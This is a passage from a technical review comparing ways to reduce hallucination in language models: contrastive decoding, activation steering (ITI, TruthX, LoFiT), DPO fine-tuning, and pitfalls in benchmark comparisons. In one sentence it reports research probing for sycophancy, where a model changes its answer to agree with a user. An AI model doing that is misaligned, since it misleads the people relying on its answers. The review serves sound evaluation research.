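Part of the gain comes from the prompt. On two of the question sets, Llama averaged 29.5 with ordinary decoding, 56.2 with Token-Guard, and 43.9 with Token-Guard but without its prompt. Because F1 rewards word overlap, a prompt that specifies the form of the answer can raise the score without making the content more accurate. The gains were smaller on medical questions, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot make up for missing domain knowledge. Before adopting Token-Guard, a developer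 should try its prompt alone, which takes very little work.

### When the model lacks the fact

A contrast can bring out a right answer as well as suppress errors, provided that the model already assigns that answer a high probability and the reference assigns it a lower one. Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the contrast removes from "Sydney" goes to other words, and in the toy example most of it goes to "Canberra".

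The cutoff sets how likely the right answer must be for the method to select it. With $c$ = 0.1, a word needs at least a tenth of the top word's probability. If Sydney has probability 0.85 and Canberra 0.05, Canberra falls below the required 0.085 and can't be selected, whatever reference is used. Removing the cutoff would make Canberra eligible, but also every improbable word with an inflated ratio.

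When the model lacks the fact, a contrast can only replace one guess with another. Asked for the mayor of a small town, a model may give a dozen common names similar probabilities. The contrast will promote whichever name's probability differs most from the reference, and the answer will sound as confident as before. When Chuang and colleagues applied DoLa to GPT-2 Medium, which has only 335 million parameters, its accuracy on FACTOR's news items fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They suspect that such a small model has learned too few facts for its layers to differ in a useful way. They also acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation that a model learned in training, which is what many TruthfulQA questions test.

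A decoding method can deal with a missing fact in two ways. If a passage contains the fact, context-aware decoding can help the model use it, as in the World Cup example. Otherwise, the decoder can favor abstention. Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, which Huang reviews, runs the model with three prompts: one that relies on memory, one that includes the passage and one that asks it to abstain. It then takes a weighted average of the logits:

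$$z = w_m z_{\text{memory}} + w_c z_{\text{passage}} + (1 - w_m - w_c)\, z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The weights depend on how confident the model is with each of the two sources, compared with a prompt that has no content. When it is confident with neither, the abstaining prompt determines the output. This works only as well as the model's confidence tracks what is correct, so the model would still repeat a myth it is confident about.

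Much of the training described earlier has a similar limit. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also mainly recovered answers that the model could already produce. Only training on new facts can add them to the weights, at the risk of making the model forget others.

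## Editing internal activations

Activation editing acts before decoding by changing the vectors from which the model computes its predictions. It aims to make answers reflect information about truth that the activations carry but the model does not use.

### Finding a direction and adding it

Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention (ITI) to close the gap of about 40 points between the accuracy of their probes and that of LLaMA 7B's written answers. The method has five steps:

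1. Split the reference answers in TruthfulQA into 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer, each labeled true or false. Run every pair through the model and record the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Fit a linear probe to each head. The probe multiplies the head's activations by a set of weights and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is true. Four fifths of the pairs are for fitting and the rest are for testing.
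3. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keep the best. Li and colleagues kept 48 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA 7B.
4. For each of these heads, average the activations for true answers and for false answers. The editing direction runs from the false average to the true one.
5. While the model writes, add a multiple of this direction to the head's output at every token.

With the edit, the attention part of a layer becomes

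$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h} Q_\ell^h \left( \text{Att}_\ell^h(P_\ell^h x_\ell) + \alpha\, \sigma_\ell^h\, \theta_\ell^h \right)$$

The matrix $P$ maps the running vector $x$ into the head's smaller space, and $Q$ maps the result back. The editing direction $\theta$ has length 1 in the chosen heads and is zero in all others. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely the head's activations normally spread along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 15, the edit moves the head's output by 3 units.

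Li and colleagues chose a strength of 15, which is a very large push. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. If true and false answers formed two bell curves of equal width, that accuracy would put their averages about two standard deviations apart. The edit therefore pushes the head's output for a false answer far past where true answers usually lie.

The probes only choose the heads. Li and colleagues also tried using the probe weights as the editing direction, along with two other alternatives, each at its own best strength:

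| Direction | True×Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Random | 31.2 | 25.8 |
| Found without true/false labels | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 27.0 |
| False average to true average | 42.3 | 28.8 |

Shifting the activations in a random direction barely changed the scores, so the gain does not come from disturbing the model in general. Huang recommends this control for any claim about steering. The table also shows that the direction a classifier uses to separate true from false answers is not necessarily the best one for changing the model's answers.

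### How strong an edit should be

As the edit strength α increases, True×Info rises and then falls. A stronger edit makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often, which counts as truthful but not as informative. The table shows the effect of ITI on three related models. Li and colleagues reported the truthful share and True×Info, and dividing True×Info by the truthful share gives the informative share.

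| Model | True (%) | Informative (%) | True×Info | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6 → 45.1 | 97 → 94 | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99 → 98 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 93 → 84 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA 7B with further training on instructions or conversations. ITI doubled Alpaca's True×Info score with almost no loss of informativeness. With ITI, Vicuna answered nearly nine in ten questions truthfully, but more of its answers were uninformative. The right intervention strength depends on how much worse a false answer is than an uninformative one, and Li and colleagues let the user choose it.

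Editing only some heads also helps keep answers informative. When Li and colleagues edited every head, the best True×Info score was 35.4. When they instead picked the same number of individual activations from across all heads, 55.3% of answers were truthful, but only about 71% were informative.

ITI raised MC1 by only 3 to 6 points, so it changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked the answer choices. When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, a prompt containing sample questions and answers scored 49.5 on True×Info, compared with 43.5 for ITI. Combining the two gave 51.4.

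The effect was also much weaker on a newer model. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) evaluated ITI on Llama 2 7B Chat, using published models and outputs. The truthful share rose from 37.0% to 41.7%, but the informative share fell from 86.3% to 77.7%, leaving True×Info almost unchanged (31.9 before, 32.4 after). The edited model answered 187 of the 817 questions with phrases like "I have no comment". Zhang and colleagues were presenting a competing method and may not have tuned ITI for this model, so their result is not a clean replication. But it shows that the Alpaca result is a poor guide to ITI's effect elsewhere.

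### Storing the edit in the weights

The vector that ITI adds does not depend on the question or on the words written so far. A developer can therefore compute it once for each layer and store it as a bias, a fixed set of numbers that the layer adds to its output:

$$b_\ell = \alpha \sum_h Q_\ell^h\, \sigma_\ell^h\, \theta_\ell^h$$

A model with the edit stored in its parameters gives exactly the same answers as one edited while it runs, and it needs almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues published a version of Llama 2 7B with the edit stored this way.

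Activation editing is close to fine-tuning. In LLaMA 7B, the edit that ITI stores has at most 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 numbers in all, roughly a tenth of what Faithful Finetuning trains. The main difference is how a developer finds the numbers. ITI takes them from averages over labeled answers, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them step by step to lower a loss. A later method called LoFiT uses the fine-tuning approach to train vectors for selected heads. ITI also keeps the strength of the edit as a separate setting, so a developer can weaken or remove the edit without retraining.

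### Separating truth from meaning with TruthX

A false answer usually differs from a true one in wording as well as truth, so the difference between their average activations mixes the two. TruthX is designed to separate them. It also edits the outputs of feed-forward modules, which ITI does not change.

Zhang and colleagues record activations only for tokens that appear in both a true and a false answer to the same question, so that the word is the same and only the truth of the answer around it differs. If the question is "Are you a human?", the true answer is "No, I'm an AI assistant" and the false one is "Yes, I'm Bob", these include the tokens of "I'm". They then train a small network, an auto-encoder, on these activations. Its truthful encoder compresses each activation into 1,024 numbers meant to capture truth, and its semantic encoder compresses the same activation into another 1,024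 numbers meant to capture meaning. A decoder rebuilds the original activation from both.

Three losses train the auto-encoder together:

- A reconstruction loss penalizes differences between the rebuilt activation and the original.
- A contrastive loss shapes the two codes. In the truthful code, it pulls activations from true answers together and pushes them away from those of false answers. In the semantic code, it pulls together the two versions of the same token and pushes different tokens apart.
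- An editing loss swaps the truthful codes of a true and a false version of a token. The decoder should then turn each activation into the other.

After training, the average truthful code of true answers minus that of false answers gives a direction δ. To edit an activation $x$, TruthX decodes it twice, once with its truthful code moved by +δ and once by −δ, and adds the difference:

$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha \left[ D(x, +\delta) - D(x, -\delta) \right]$$

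Here $D$ is the decoded activation. The edit depends on $x$, so it changes from token to token and can't be reduced to a fixed bias. The code page for ICTNLP's *TruthX* offers a version of Llama 2 7B Chat with the edit built in, but that model presumably has to run the auto-encoder during generation.

In TruthX, Zhang and colleagues edit only ten of the 64 modules, choosing those whose truthful codes best separate true from false answers on validation data. Hu and colleagues borrowed this selection procedure for Faithful Finetuning.

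On Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthX raised True×Info from 31.9 to 65.5 and MC1 from 34.6 to 54.2. Unlike ITI, it also made answers slightly more informative (89.7%, up from 86.3%). The same edited model didn't produce both main scores, because TruthX used an editing strength of 1.0 for written answers (True×Info) and 4.5 for multiple choice (MC1).

The best evidence that δ is related to truth comes from changing it. Editing along five random directions left MC1 at about 35.0, while reversing δ lowered it to 15.5. When asked what type of animal it was, the unedited model said it was a human. With TruthX it said it was a computer program, and with the reversed edit it wrote "I am a dragon." Without the contrastive loss, the edit had no effect on MC1.

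True×Info rose by an average of about 21 points across 13 models, with gains ranging from 2 points for one ChatGLM3 model to 34 for Llama 2 7B Chat. An edit works only within a model family. On Llama 2 7B Chat, an auto-encoder trained on the activations of the original Llama 2 raised MC1 by 11 points, but one trained on those of Mistral 7B lowered it by 16. A developer who moves to a new model family has to collect activations from it and train a new auto-encoder.

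### When an edit backfires

Answers can improve on average even when many of them get worse. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this for a simple form of activation editing. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and attitudes. For each set, they recorded the activations in one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat for 250 pairs of answers, one showing the target behavior and one not. They averaged the differences within the pairs to get a steering vector, then added it to the activations on 500 new questions.

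The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they moved the model the wrong way, lowering the logit of the target answer relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across question sets. Such a reversal doesn't always change the final answer, since the answer the model already favored may stay ahead.

A steering vector computed as an average can move some examples away from their target answers. Suppose the differences for three pairs of answers are (4, 0), (4, 1) and (−2, 2). Their average is (2, 1), which points broadly the same way as the first two. But for the third pair, moving toward the target answer means moving left, and the steering vector moves right. The dot product of the two vectors is 2 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −2, which is negative, so the edit moves that example away from its target answer.

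Braun and colleagues found that the geometry of the training activations partly predicts how well steering works. Steering worked better on question sets where the differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where those activations formed separate clusters along the steering vector. A developer can check both properties before editing any activations.

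*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiments, posted in February 2026, gives a simple measure of how well the differences agree. It divides the length of each difference by the length of the average difference. The ratio is 1 if all the differences are identical, and it rises as they cancel out more. It centered near 2 in the sets that were easiest to steer and averaged more than 4 in the hardest. For differences of equal length, a ratio of 2 means that a typical difference is at an angle of about 60 degrees to the steering vector (a cosine of 0.5). So even in the sets that were easiest to steer, the vector only roughly fits individual examples.

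Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but each moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way. This suggests that the problem is using one fixed vector for a behavior that the model represents in several ways.

Both works use one model, and their questions are mostly not factual, so the one-third figure does not apply directly to ITI or TruthX. But ITI also adds a fixed vector, and it made Llama 1's answers to factual medical questions less accurate when Tian and colleagues tested it. Edits that adapt to the input might be more reliable, but Braun and colleagues did not test them. TruthX adapts its edits to some extent, and *TruthFlow* (2025) trains a model to compute a separate correction for each question.

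### Whether the direction represents truth

ITI and TruthX both learn their directions from TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. These directions could represent truth in general, or only the difference between true and false answers to that kind of question.

Zhang and colleagues' results on other benchmarks point toward the narrower reading. Their edit raised MC1 by 19.6 points on TruthfulQA, but it raised multiple-choice accuracy by only 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 0.04 on TriviaQA and 0.2 to 1.2 on the three parts of FACTOR. Some of the difference may be due to facts the model never learned, which no edit can supply. Editing is better suited to the misconceptions tested in TruthfulQA, because the training data often contains both the myth and its correction.

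The edit may also have learned to push the model toward denial. The true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens or that no such thing exists. TruthX's sample answers fit this pattern. In one, 123 Sesame Street is not a real address, and in another, there is no scientific evidence of alien UFOs. Both answers are correct, but a push toward denial would cause errors on questions where the surprising answer is true.

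Research on simpler statements shows that a probe trained to detect truth can easily pick up wording instead. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated the original sentences almost perfectly but scored true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, although at layer 12 a direction that flips with negation still accounted for as much of the variation between true and false sentences as one that doesn't. ITI's best head was in layer 14 of an older model and TruthX works best in layers 10 to 20, so these edits may act partly where truth and wording are still mixed.

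Results on transfer between tasks conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most probes failed on tasks they were not trained on, and that the directions learned for different tasks had little in common. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, probes trained on simple factual statements judged answers to exam questions better than probes trained on the exam itself. Training data explains part of this conflict. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that adding more kinds of data made a probe generalize much better, while adding more examples mattered less. This suggests that TruthfulQA alone is a poor source for a general direction.

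Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They argue that a model contains both general and specialized truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of data picks up a mixture of the two. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional, worked well on the other four, but were close to chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data worked well on all of these tasks, so a general direction exists.

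Ying and colleagues found that steering the model along specialized directions made it more confident in right answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along that general direction made it slightly worse. A direction learned from TruthfulQA may therefore work well on TruthfulQA partly because it is narrow. Labeled answers from a developer's intended use are probably a better source of directions than a public benchmark. Developers would not need to label many, since Li and colleagues found that ITI needs as few as 40 examples.

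Even a good direction for factual truth would not make a model faithful to a supplied passage. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that edits that reduce one kind of error often increase the other. Its method edits for both at once, because the two overlap in the activations. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026), steering a model toward its passage improved accuracy when the passage contained updated facts that contradicted the model's memory, and did little harm when there was no passage. But when the passage was a distractor, every steering method tested significantly lowered accuracy on every model. This kind of edit would therefore cause errors if a search system often returned irrelevant passages.

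## Comparing the three approaches fairly

Hu and colleagues compared Faithful Finetuning with decoding methods and activation editing, and also combined it with TruthX. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. SH2 is a contrastive decoding method whose scores come from its developers.

| Method | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 58.7 | 24.6 | 37.8 |
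| SH2 (decoding) | 73.7 | 64.1 | 33.9 | 57.1 |
| TruthX (editing) | 63.7 | 62.3 | 50.7 | 70.9 |
| Faithful Finetuning | 74.9 | 61.1 | 24.5 | 38.6 |
| TruthX and Faithful Finetuning | 65.4 | 63.7 | 51.4 | 74.0 |

Used alone, Faithful Finetuning got 28 more of the 1,036 news items right, 72 more of the 2,994 Wikipedia items, and one fewer of the 817 MC1 questions. Most MC1 questions list four or five answers, so random guessing would score 20% to 25%, about what the model scored before and after finetuning. SH2, which needs no training, was about 1 point worse on news, 3 points better on Wikipedia and 9 points better on MC1. These results don't support the idea that an explicit loss works better than suppression during decoding.

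TruthX doubled the MC1 score on TruthfulQA but got 88 fewer news items right. The MC1 comparison favors TruthX because it learned its editing direction from TruthfulQA, while Faithful Finetuning trained on HaluEval. Neither method trained on data like FACTOR, where Faithful Finetuning leads TruthX by 11.2 points on news and trails it by 1.2 on Wikipedia.

Adding Faithful Finetuning to TruthX raised MC1 by 0.74 points, or six more correct answers. Chance could easily produce that gain. If the two models disagreed on 50 questions, a split of 28 to 22 would give that difference, and 50 fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly almost half the time.

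### Training the vectors that ITI calculates

Another study from 2024 found that training raises MC1 far more than editing does. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, started from the same kind of edit as ITI, a fixed vector added to the output of a few attention heads. ITI calculates its vectors by averaging activations. LoFiT trains them, in two steps:

1. Multiply the output $z$ of every head by $1 + A$, number by number, and train only $A$. A penalty on the size of $A$ keeps most of its values near zero. Keep the heads where $A$ ends up largest.
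2. Discard $A$, add a vector $v$ to the output of each chosen head, and train only these vectors.

$$\text{Step 1: } z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z \qquad\qquad \text{Step 2: } z \leftarrow z + v$$

If a head's output is (2, −1) and $A$ is (0.5, 0), the first step changes the output to (3, −1). If the trained $v$ is (−1, 0.4), the head's output in the final model is (1, −0.6). For Llama 2 7B, Yin and colleagues kept 32 of the 1,024 heads, each with a vector of 128 numbers. The final model therefore contains only 4,096 trained numbers, compared with about 1.3 million for Faithful Finetuning. LoFiT belongs to two of the three approaches because it fine-tunes the model during training and edits activations when the model runs.

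Yin and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs of true and false reference answers from TruthfulQA. They used 326 questions for training and 82 for choosing settings, tested on the other 407, and then swapped the two halves. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B. The LoRA and RED versions were also trained with DPO on these questions. RED trains scaling factors and vectors throughout the network, about 262,000 parameters in all.

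| Method | MC1 | MC2 | True (%) | Informative (%) | True×Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 43.4 | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 |
| ITI | 33.4 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 42.6 |
| LoRA | 52.6 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 88.0 | 56.6 |
| RED | 56.3 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 |
| LoFiT | 58.1 | 75.8 | 67.2 | 87.5 | 58.9 |

LoFiT scored 56.3 on MC1 with 96 heads instead of 32, the version Yin and colleagues compared with LoRA and RED. RepE, an editing method that takes its directions from contrasting prompts, scored 46.8, so ITI is not the strongest editing method.

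Yin and colleagues also tested how much the choice of heads and the training of vectors each contribute. When they trained vectors for the heads that ITI's probes select, the MC1 score was 57.1, compared with 33.4 for ITI, which uses averaged vectors. Trained vectors on randomly chosen heads scored 46.6. More than half of the advantage over ITI therefore comes from training the vectors, and the rest from choosing the heads.

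The gain also appeared in written answers, which GPT-4 judged for truth and informativeness. Yin and colleagues couldn't use the standard judge because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 model behind it, so these True×Info scores can't be compared with those from earlier papers. On Llama 2 13B, True×Info rose from 36.3 to 60.8 with LoRA and 61.2 with LoFiT.

### Why training failed in one study and worked in the other

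Both studies fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA, but MC1 stayed flat for Hu and colleagues and rose by 24 points for Yin and colleagues. Hu and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes a model too little. This is unlikely to be a general explanation, since LoRA worked well in the LoFiT experiments, and LoFiT did even better while training far fewer parameters. However, Hu and colleagues used one tenth of the learning rate that Yin and colleagues used for LoRA, so small training steps may partly explain the flat result.

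The studies also differ in their training data and loss. Yin and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA questions with a preference loss, and Hu and colleagues trained on HaluEval with cross-entropy. Chen, Song and Li (2024), in *GRATH*, varied both the data and the loss. To compare losses, they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with right and wrong answers. The table shows their results beside those of the other two studies.

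| Loss | Training questions | Model | MC1 before | MC1 after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | HaluEval | Llama 2 7B | 24.6 | 24.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy | ARC | Llama 2 7B Chat | 30.2 | 22.4 | Chen and colleagues |
| DPO | ARC | Llama 2 7B Chat | 30.2 | 36.7 | Chen and colleagues |
| DPO | ARC | Zephyr 7B | 42.2 | 38.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| DPO | TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 52.6 | Yin and colleagues |

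On the same model and questions, training with DPO instead of cross-entropy raised the MC1 score by 14.3 points. One would expect this if cross-entropy also raises the probability of plausible wrong answers. DPO trains exactly the comparison that MC1 scores. But DPO lowered the score of Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, so a preference loss does not guarantee a gain on unfamiliar questions.

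To test how training data affects scores, Chen and colleagues trained on 700 TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other 117. They rewrote the training answers in varying degrees of Shakespearean style. Models scored lower the further the style moved from the original, whether they were trained with cross-entropy or DPO. In a second experiment, replacing ARC questions with TruthfulQA questions usually raised scores. The test set is small, so each question counts for 0.85 points, but the trends are consistent. Most models trained with cross-entropy scored below the untrained model, while most trained with DPO scored above it.

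Both explanations therefore have some experimental support, but the evidence is stronger for the one based on the loss. Cross-entropy didn't help in the original ITI experiments either, even with questions from TruthfulQA, which is why Yin and colleagues chose DPO. Nobody in these three studies tested either explanation on Faithful Finetuning itself. HaluEval includes a wrong answer to every question, so a developer could run DPO on the same 10,000 examples and see whether MC1 changes.

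### The same model with different scores

A score from one paper is a poor baseline for a method in another, because the same model's MC1 score varies between papers even without any intervention. Hu and colleagues report 24.6 for Llama 2 7B, while Yin and colleagues report 28.4. Llama 2 7B Chat scores 30.2 in *GRATH*, 33.7 in *LOFIT* and 34.6 in *TruthX*. These gaps of about 4 points are more than five times the gain from adding Faithful Finetuning to TruthX. Differences in prompts and numerical precision may explain some of them. For example, Hu and colleagues loaded the model in 8-bit precision, while Yin and colleagues used full precision.

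The full results table in Faithful Finetuning mixes base models. It lists DoLa and ITI under the first LLaMA 7B, TruthX under Llama 2 7B, and ICD under a chat model. The ITI row also seems to have the wrong label. Wizwand's *Multiple-choice tasks on FACTOR*, an online collection of benchmark results, gives exactly the same two FACTOR scores for ITI, 53.28 and 43.82, but lists them under Llama 2 7B Chat. Hu and colleagues used published models and outputs for this row, and the model that the developers of ITI published is a version of Llama 2 7B Chat. The choice of baseline changes what ITI appears to do:

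| Baseline | MC1 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, as printed | 23.6 → 34.6 | 58.4 → 53.3 | 58.6 → 43.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.6 → 34.6 | 64.7 → 53.3 | 57.0 → 43.8 |

ITI seems to add 11 points to MC1, with a moderate drop on news, when measured against the printed baseline. Measured against the chat model, it adds nothing to MC1 and the drop on news is more than twice as large.

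The effect of TruthX also depends on the base model. TruthX lowered the news score of Llama 2 7B by 8.5 points, but Wizwand shows a small rise on Llama 2 7B Chat, from 64.7 to 65.8. Even if the two tests used different editing strengths, which is possible, TruthX does not always cause a large drop.

A baseline method may also have been inactive during testing. Chen and colleagues tested the published ITI model, and its scores matched those of unedited Llama 2 7B Chat to two decimals on four of five measures, including MC1, and differed by 0.03 points on the fifth. An edit strong enough to matter should change the scores more than that. The software may have skipped the stored edit when loading the model. When Yin and colleagues ran ITI themselves on the same chat model, MC1 rose from 33.7 to 40.0.

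### Checkpoints chosen on the test questions

The combined model in Hu and colleagues' main table has the same scores as the ablation checkpoint with the highest MC2 on TruthfulQA, so the choice of checkpoint inflates that result too. At the checkpoint with the highest MC1, the combined model beats TruthX by 2.2 points on MC2 instead of 3.1.

Chen and colleagues chose 1,000 training steps and two rounds of DPO after seeing how each affected TruthfulQA scores, then reported results on the whole benchmark. Yin and colleagues set aside 82 questions for such choices, so their score of 58.1 for LoFiT is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions of the same kind.

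### Ranking answers and writing them

Hu and colleagues report no results for answers that the model writes itself. Scores for ready-made text can rise while the answers a user sees stay the same, as DoLa's scoring error showed.

A method can raise multiple-choice scores while barely improving the combined score for written answers. In the LoFiT experiments, ITI raised Llama 2 13B's MC1 from 29.1 to 32.7 and the truthful share of its written answers from 38.6% to 46.9%. But the informative share fell from 93.9% to 78.5%, so True×Info rose only from 36.3 to 36.8. The choice of test can also affect how methods rank. On Llama 2 7B, RED and the 96-head version of LoFiT have the same MC1, but RED leads by 1.9 points on True×Info.

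Huang recommends comparing methods at the same coverage, the share of questions they answer. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 18 wrong, an error rate of 20%. With a new method, it answers 60 and gets 9 wrong, or 15%. The method may have improved the answers, or it may only have dropped the hard questions. To find out, a tester can take the 60 answers in which the original model was most confident and count the errors. If there are also 9, a confidence threshold would have lowered the error rate just as much.

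### What TruthfulQA rewards besides truth

Training and TruthX's edit may both lead a model to favor the denials and qualified statements common among TruthfulQA's true answers, without making it better at telling true from false.

There are signs that training on TruthfulQA teaches models to hedge and deny as well as to answer correctly. Yin and colleagues multiplied LoFiT's trained vectors by the matrix that produces the logits, to see which tokens each vector promotes. For vectors trained on TruthfulQA, the top tokens included "actual", "except", "rarely" and "particularly". Their sample answers from Llama 2 13B show a similar pattern. Asked for the largest living animal that eats only plants, the untrained model answered the elephant, which is close to the reference answer, the African bush elephant. The LoRA version answered, "There are no such species." Asked about the red liquid from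 a cooked steak, both trained versions hedged. The LoRA version wrongly answered that it was most likely blood, while the LoFiT version correctly answered that it was most likely myoglobin. A few selected examples can't show how common such errors are, and the trained models' higher shares of truthful answers suggest that training corrected more answers than it spoiled.

The training data in *GRATH* gives a stronger reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues didn't use human-written answers for their main method:

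1. The model writes a right and a wrong answer to each ARC question, after seeing six examples in the style of TruthfulQA.
2. DPO trains the model to prefer its own "right" answers.
3. The improved model rewrites the right answers, and a second round of DPO follows.

MC1 rose from 30.2 to 54.7 on Llama 2 7B Chat, much more than with ARC's own verified answers (36.7), even though some of the "right" answers used in training were false. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, whether or not the preferred one is true. That difference could be mostly wording. Replacing the six TruthfulQA examples with examples from HaluEval gave worse results, which also suggests that resemblance to the test matters. In the second round, the activations for the right and wrong answers were further apart, and pairs from that round trained the original model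 better, but the greater separation does not necessarily mean that the answers were more accurate.

Two simple checks can expose a shortcut. One is to show the model the listed answers without the question. If it still picks the true ones far more often than chance, it can identify them from their wording. The other is to write questions where the surprising claim is true, so that a model that habitually denies such claims will make errors. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its answers during training. Writing new questions avoids that problem too.

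### Whether gains add up

Hu and colleagues describe Faithful Finetuning as orthogonal to activation editing, meaning that each still helps when the other is present. Their results make it possible to compare the combined change with the sum of the separate ones, all in points relative to Llama 2 7B:

| Test | Faithful Finetuning | TruthX | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTOR, news | +2.7 | −8.5 | −5.8 | −6.8 |
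| FACTOR, Wikipedia | +2.4 | +3.6 | +6.0 | +5.0 |
| MC1 | −0.1 | +26.1 | +26.0 | +26.8 |
| MC2 | +0.9 | +33.2 | +34.0 | +36.2 |

The effects of fine-tuning and TruthX are roughly additive. On FACTOR, the combination gains 1 point less than the sum of the separate gains. On TruthfulQA it gains slightly more than the sum, but the choice of checkpoint favors it there. These results also show that TruthX's auto-encoder, which learned from the original model, still works on the fine-tuned model's activations. But the combined model is still much worse on news than the model with no intervention, so leaving TruthX out is better when accuracy on that kind of text matters.

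The gains from two methods add up only when the methods fix different mistakes. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, training fixes 20 of them, and a decoding method fixes 15. Together they fix 35 if the two sets don't overlap, but only 20 if the 15 are all among the 20. Average scores don't show this overlap, so a tester should list which wrong answers each method corrected and which correct answers it made wrong.

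Combining two training methods gave uneven results in a 2026 study of hallucination detection. Li and colleagues trained three models to vary their wording, so that wrong answers would also vary and be easier to detect. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. Across nine combinations of model and dataset, using both beat the better single method in four cases and was slightly worse in five. The largest improvement was for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, where using both raised the detection score (0.5 is chance) from 0.732 to 0.839. Either method alone raised it to about 0.81, so even in this case the combined gain was well below the sum of the two separate gains.

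### More recent comparisons

Huang's November 2026 review lists the True×Info gains of DoLa and ITI alongside a gain from search. Adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy by 47.0 points on FreshQA, a question set that includes facts that change over time. Huang concludes that such figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because each comes from a different experimental setup. The search results also gave the model new information.

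Some newer results cover only a narrow version of a method, even though they look decisive. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models, from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to a model with 7 billion. Moving activations along the direction a probe uses to detect hallucinations, at six strengths, corrected none of the hallucinated answers. However, the edit changed a single layer at a single position, by at most three standard deviations, so it was much weaker than ITI's. Small models may also have lacked the facts. The result is a good reason not to assume that a direction that detects errors will also correct them, but it doesn't show that activation editing fails in general.

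The most useful recent comparisons run trained and untrained methods on the same models. When CANOE and AdaCAD were tested this way on supplied passages, the better method depended on the dataset. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, preference training clearly beat DoLa and ITI, but only on the kind of question used in training. Together with *GRATH* and *LOFIT*, these results suggest that similarity between training and test questions often matters as much as the choice between training, decoding and editing.

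A fair comparison should also include how much computation each method needs. Each round of DPO in *GRATH* took about an hour on one GPU, compared with up to 12 hours for Faithful Finetuning. Neither adds computation when the model is used afterwards, whereas contrastive decoding adds some for every word. Applying a steering vector takes little computation, but finding the right layers and strength may take many trial runs.

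### A checklist for comparing methods

These questions apply both to reading a published claim and to planning a test:

1. Did all methods start from the same model, with the same prompt and numerical precision? If not, only each method's gain over its own baseline means anything.
2. Was every method really switched on? Scores identical to the untouched model's suggest that one was not.
3. Did the methods learn from the same labeled questions? A method that trained on the benchmark's own questions has an advantage over one that did not, and a second test on unfamiliar questions shows how large it is.
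4. If two trained methods differ, do they differ only in the loss? Otherwise the data, the learning rate or the choice of layers may explain the result.
5. Did the researchers choose checkpoints, strengths and other settings on separate questions? They should also repeat the training with several random seeds and state how many questions a gain represents.
6. Did the model write its own answers? The truthful and informative shares belong in separate columns, and methods that abstain need a comparison at equal coverage.
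7. Could a change in wording explain the gain? Answers shown without their questions, and questions with surprising true answers, help to rule this out.
8. Did the test cover both factual correctness and faithfulness to a passage? Wang and colleagues found that reducing one kind of error often increases the other.
9. For a combination, are there results for the original model, each method alone, and both together? The strength of an edit may need tuning again after fine-tuning.
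10. How much preparation does each method need, and how much extra computation per answer?

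## Measuring the cost in fluency and general performance

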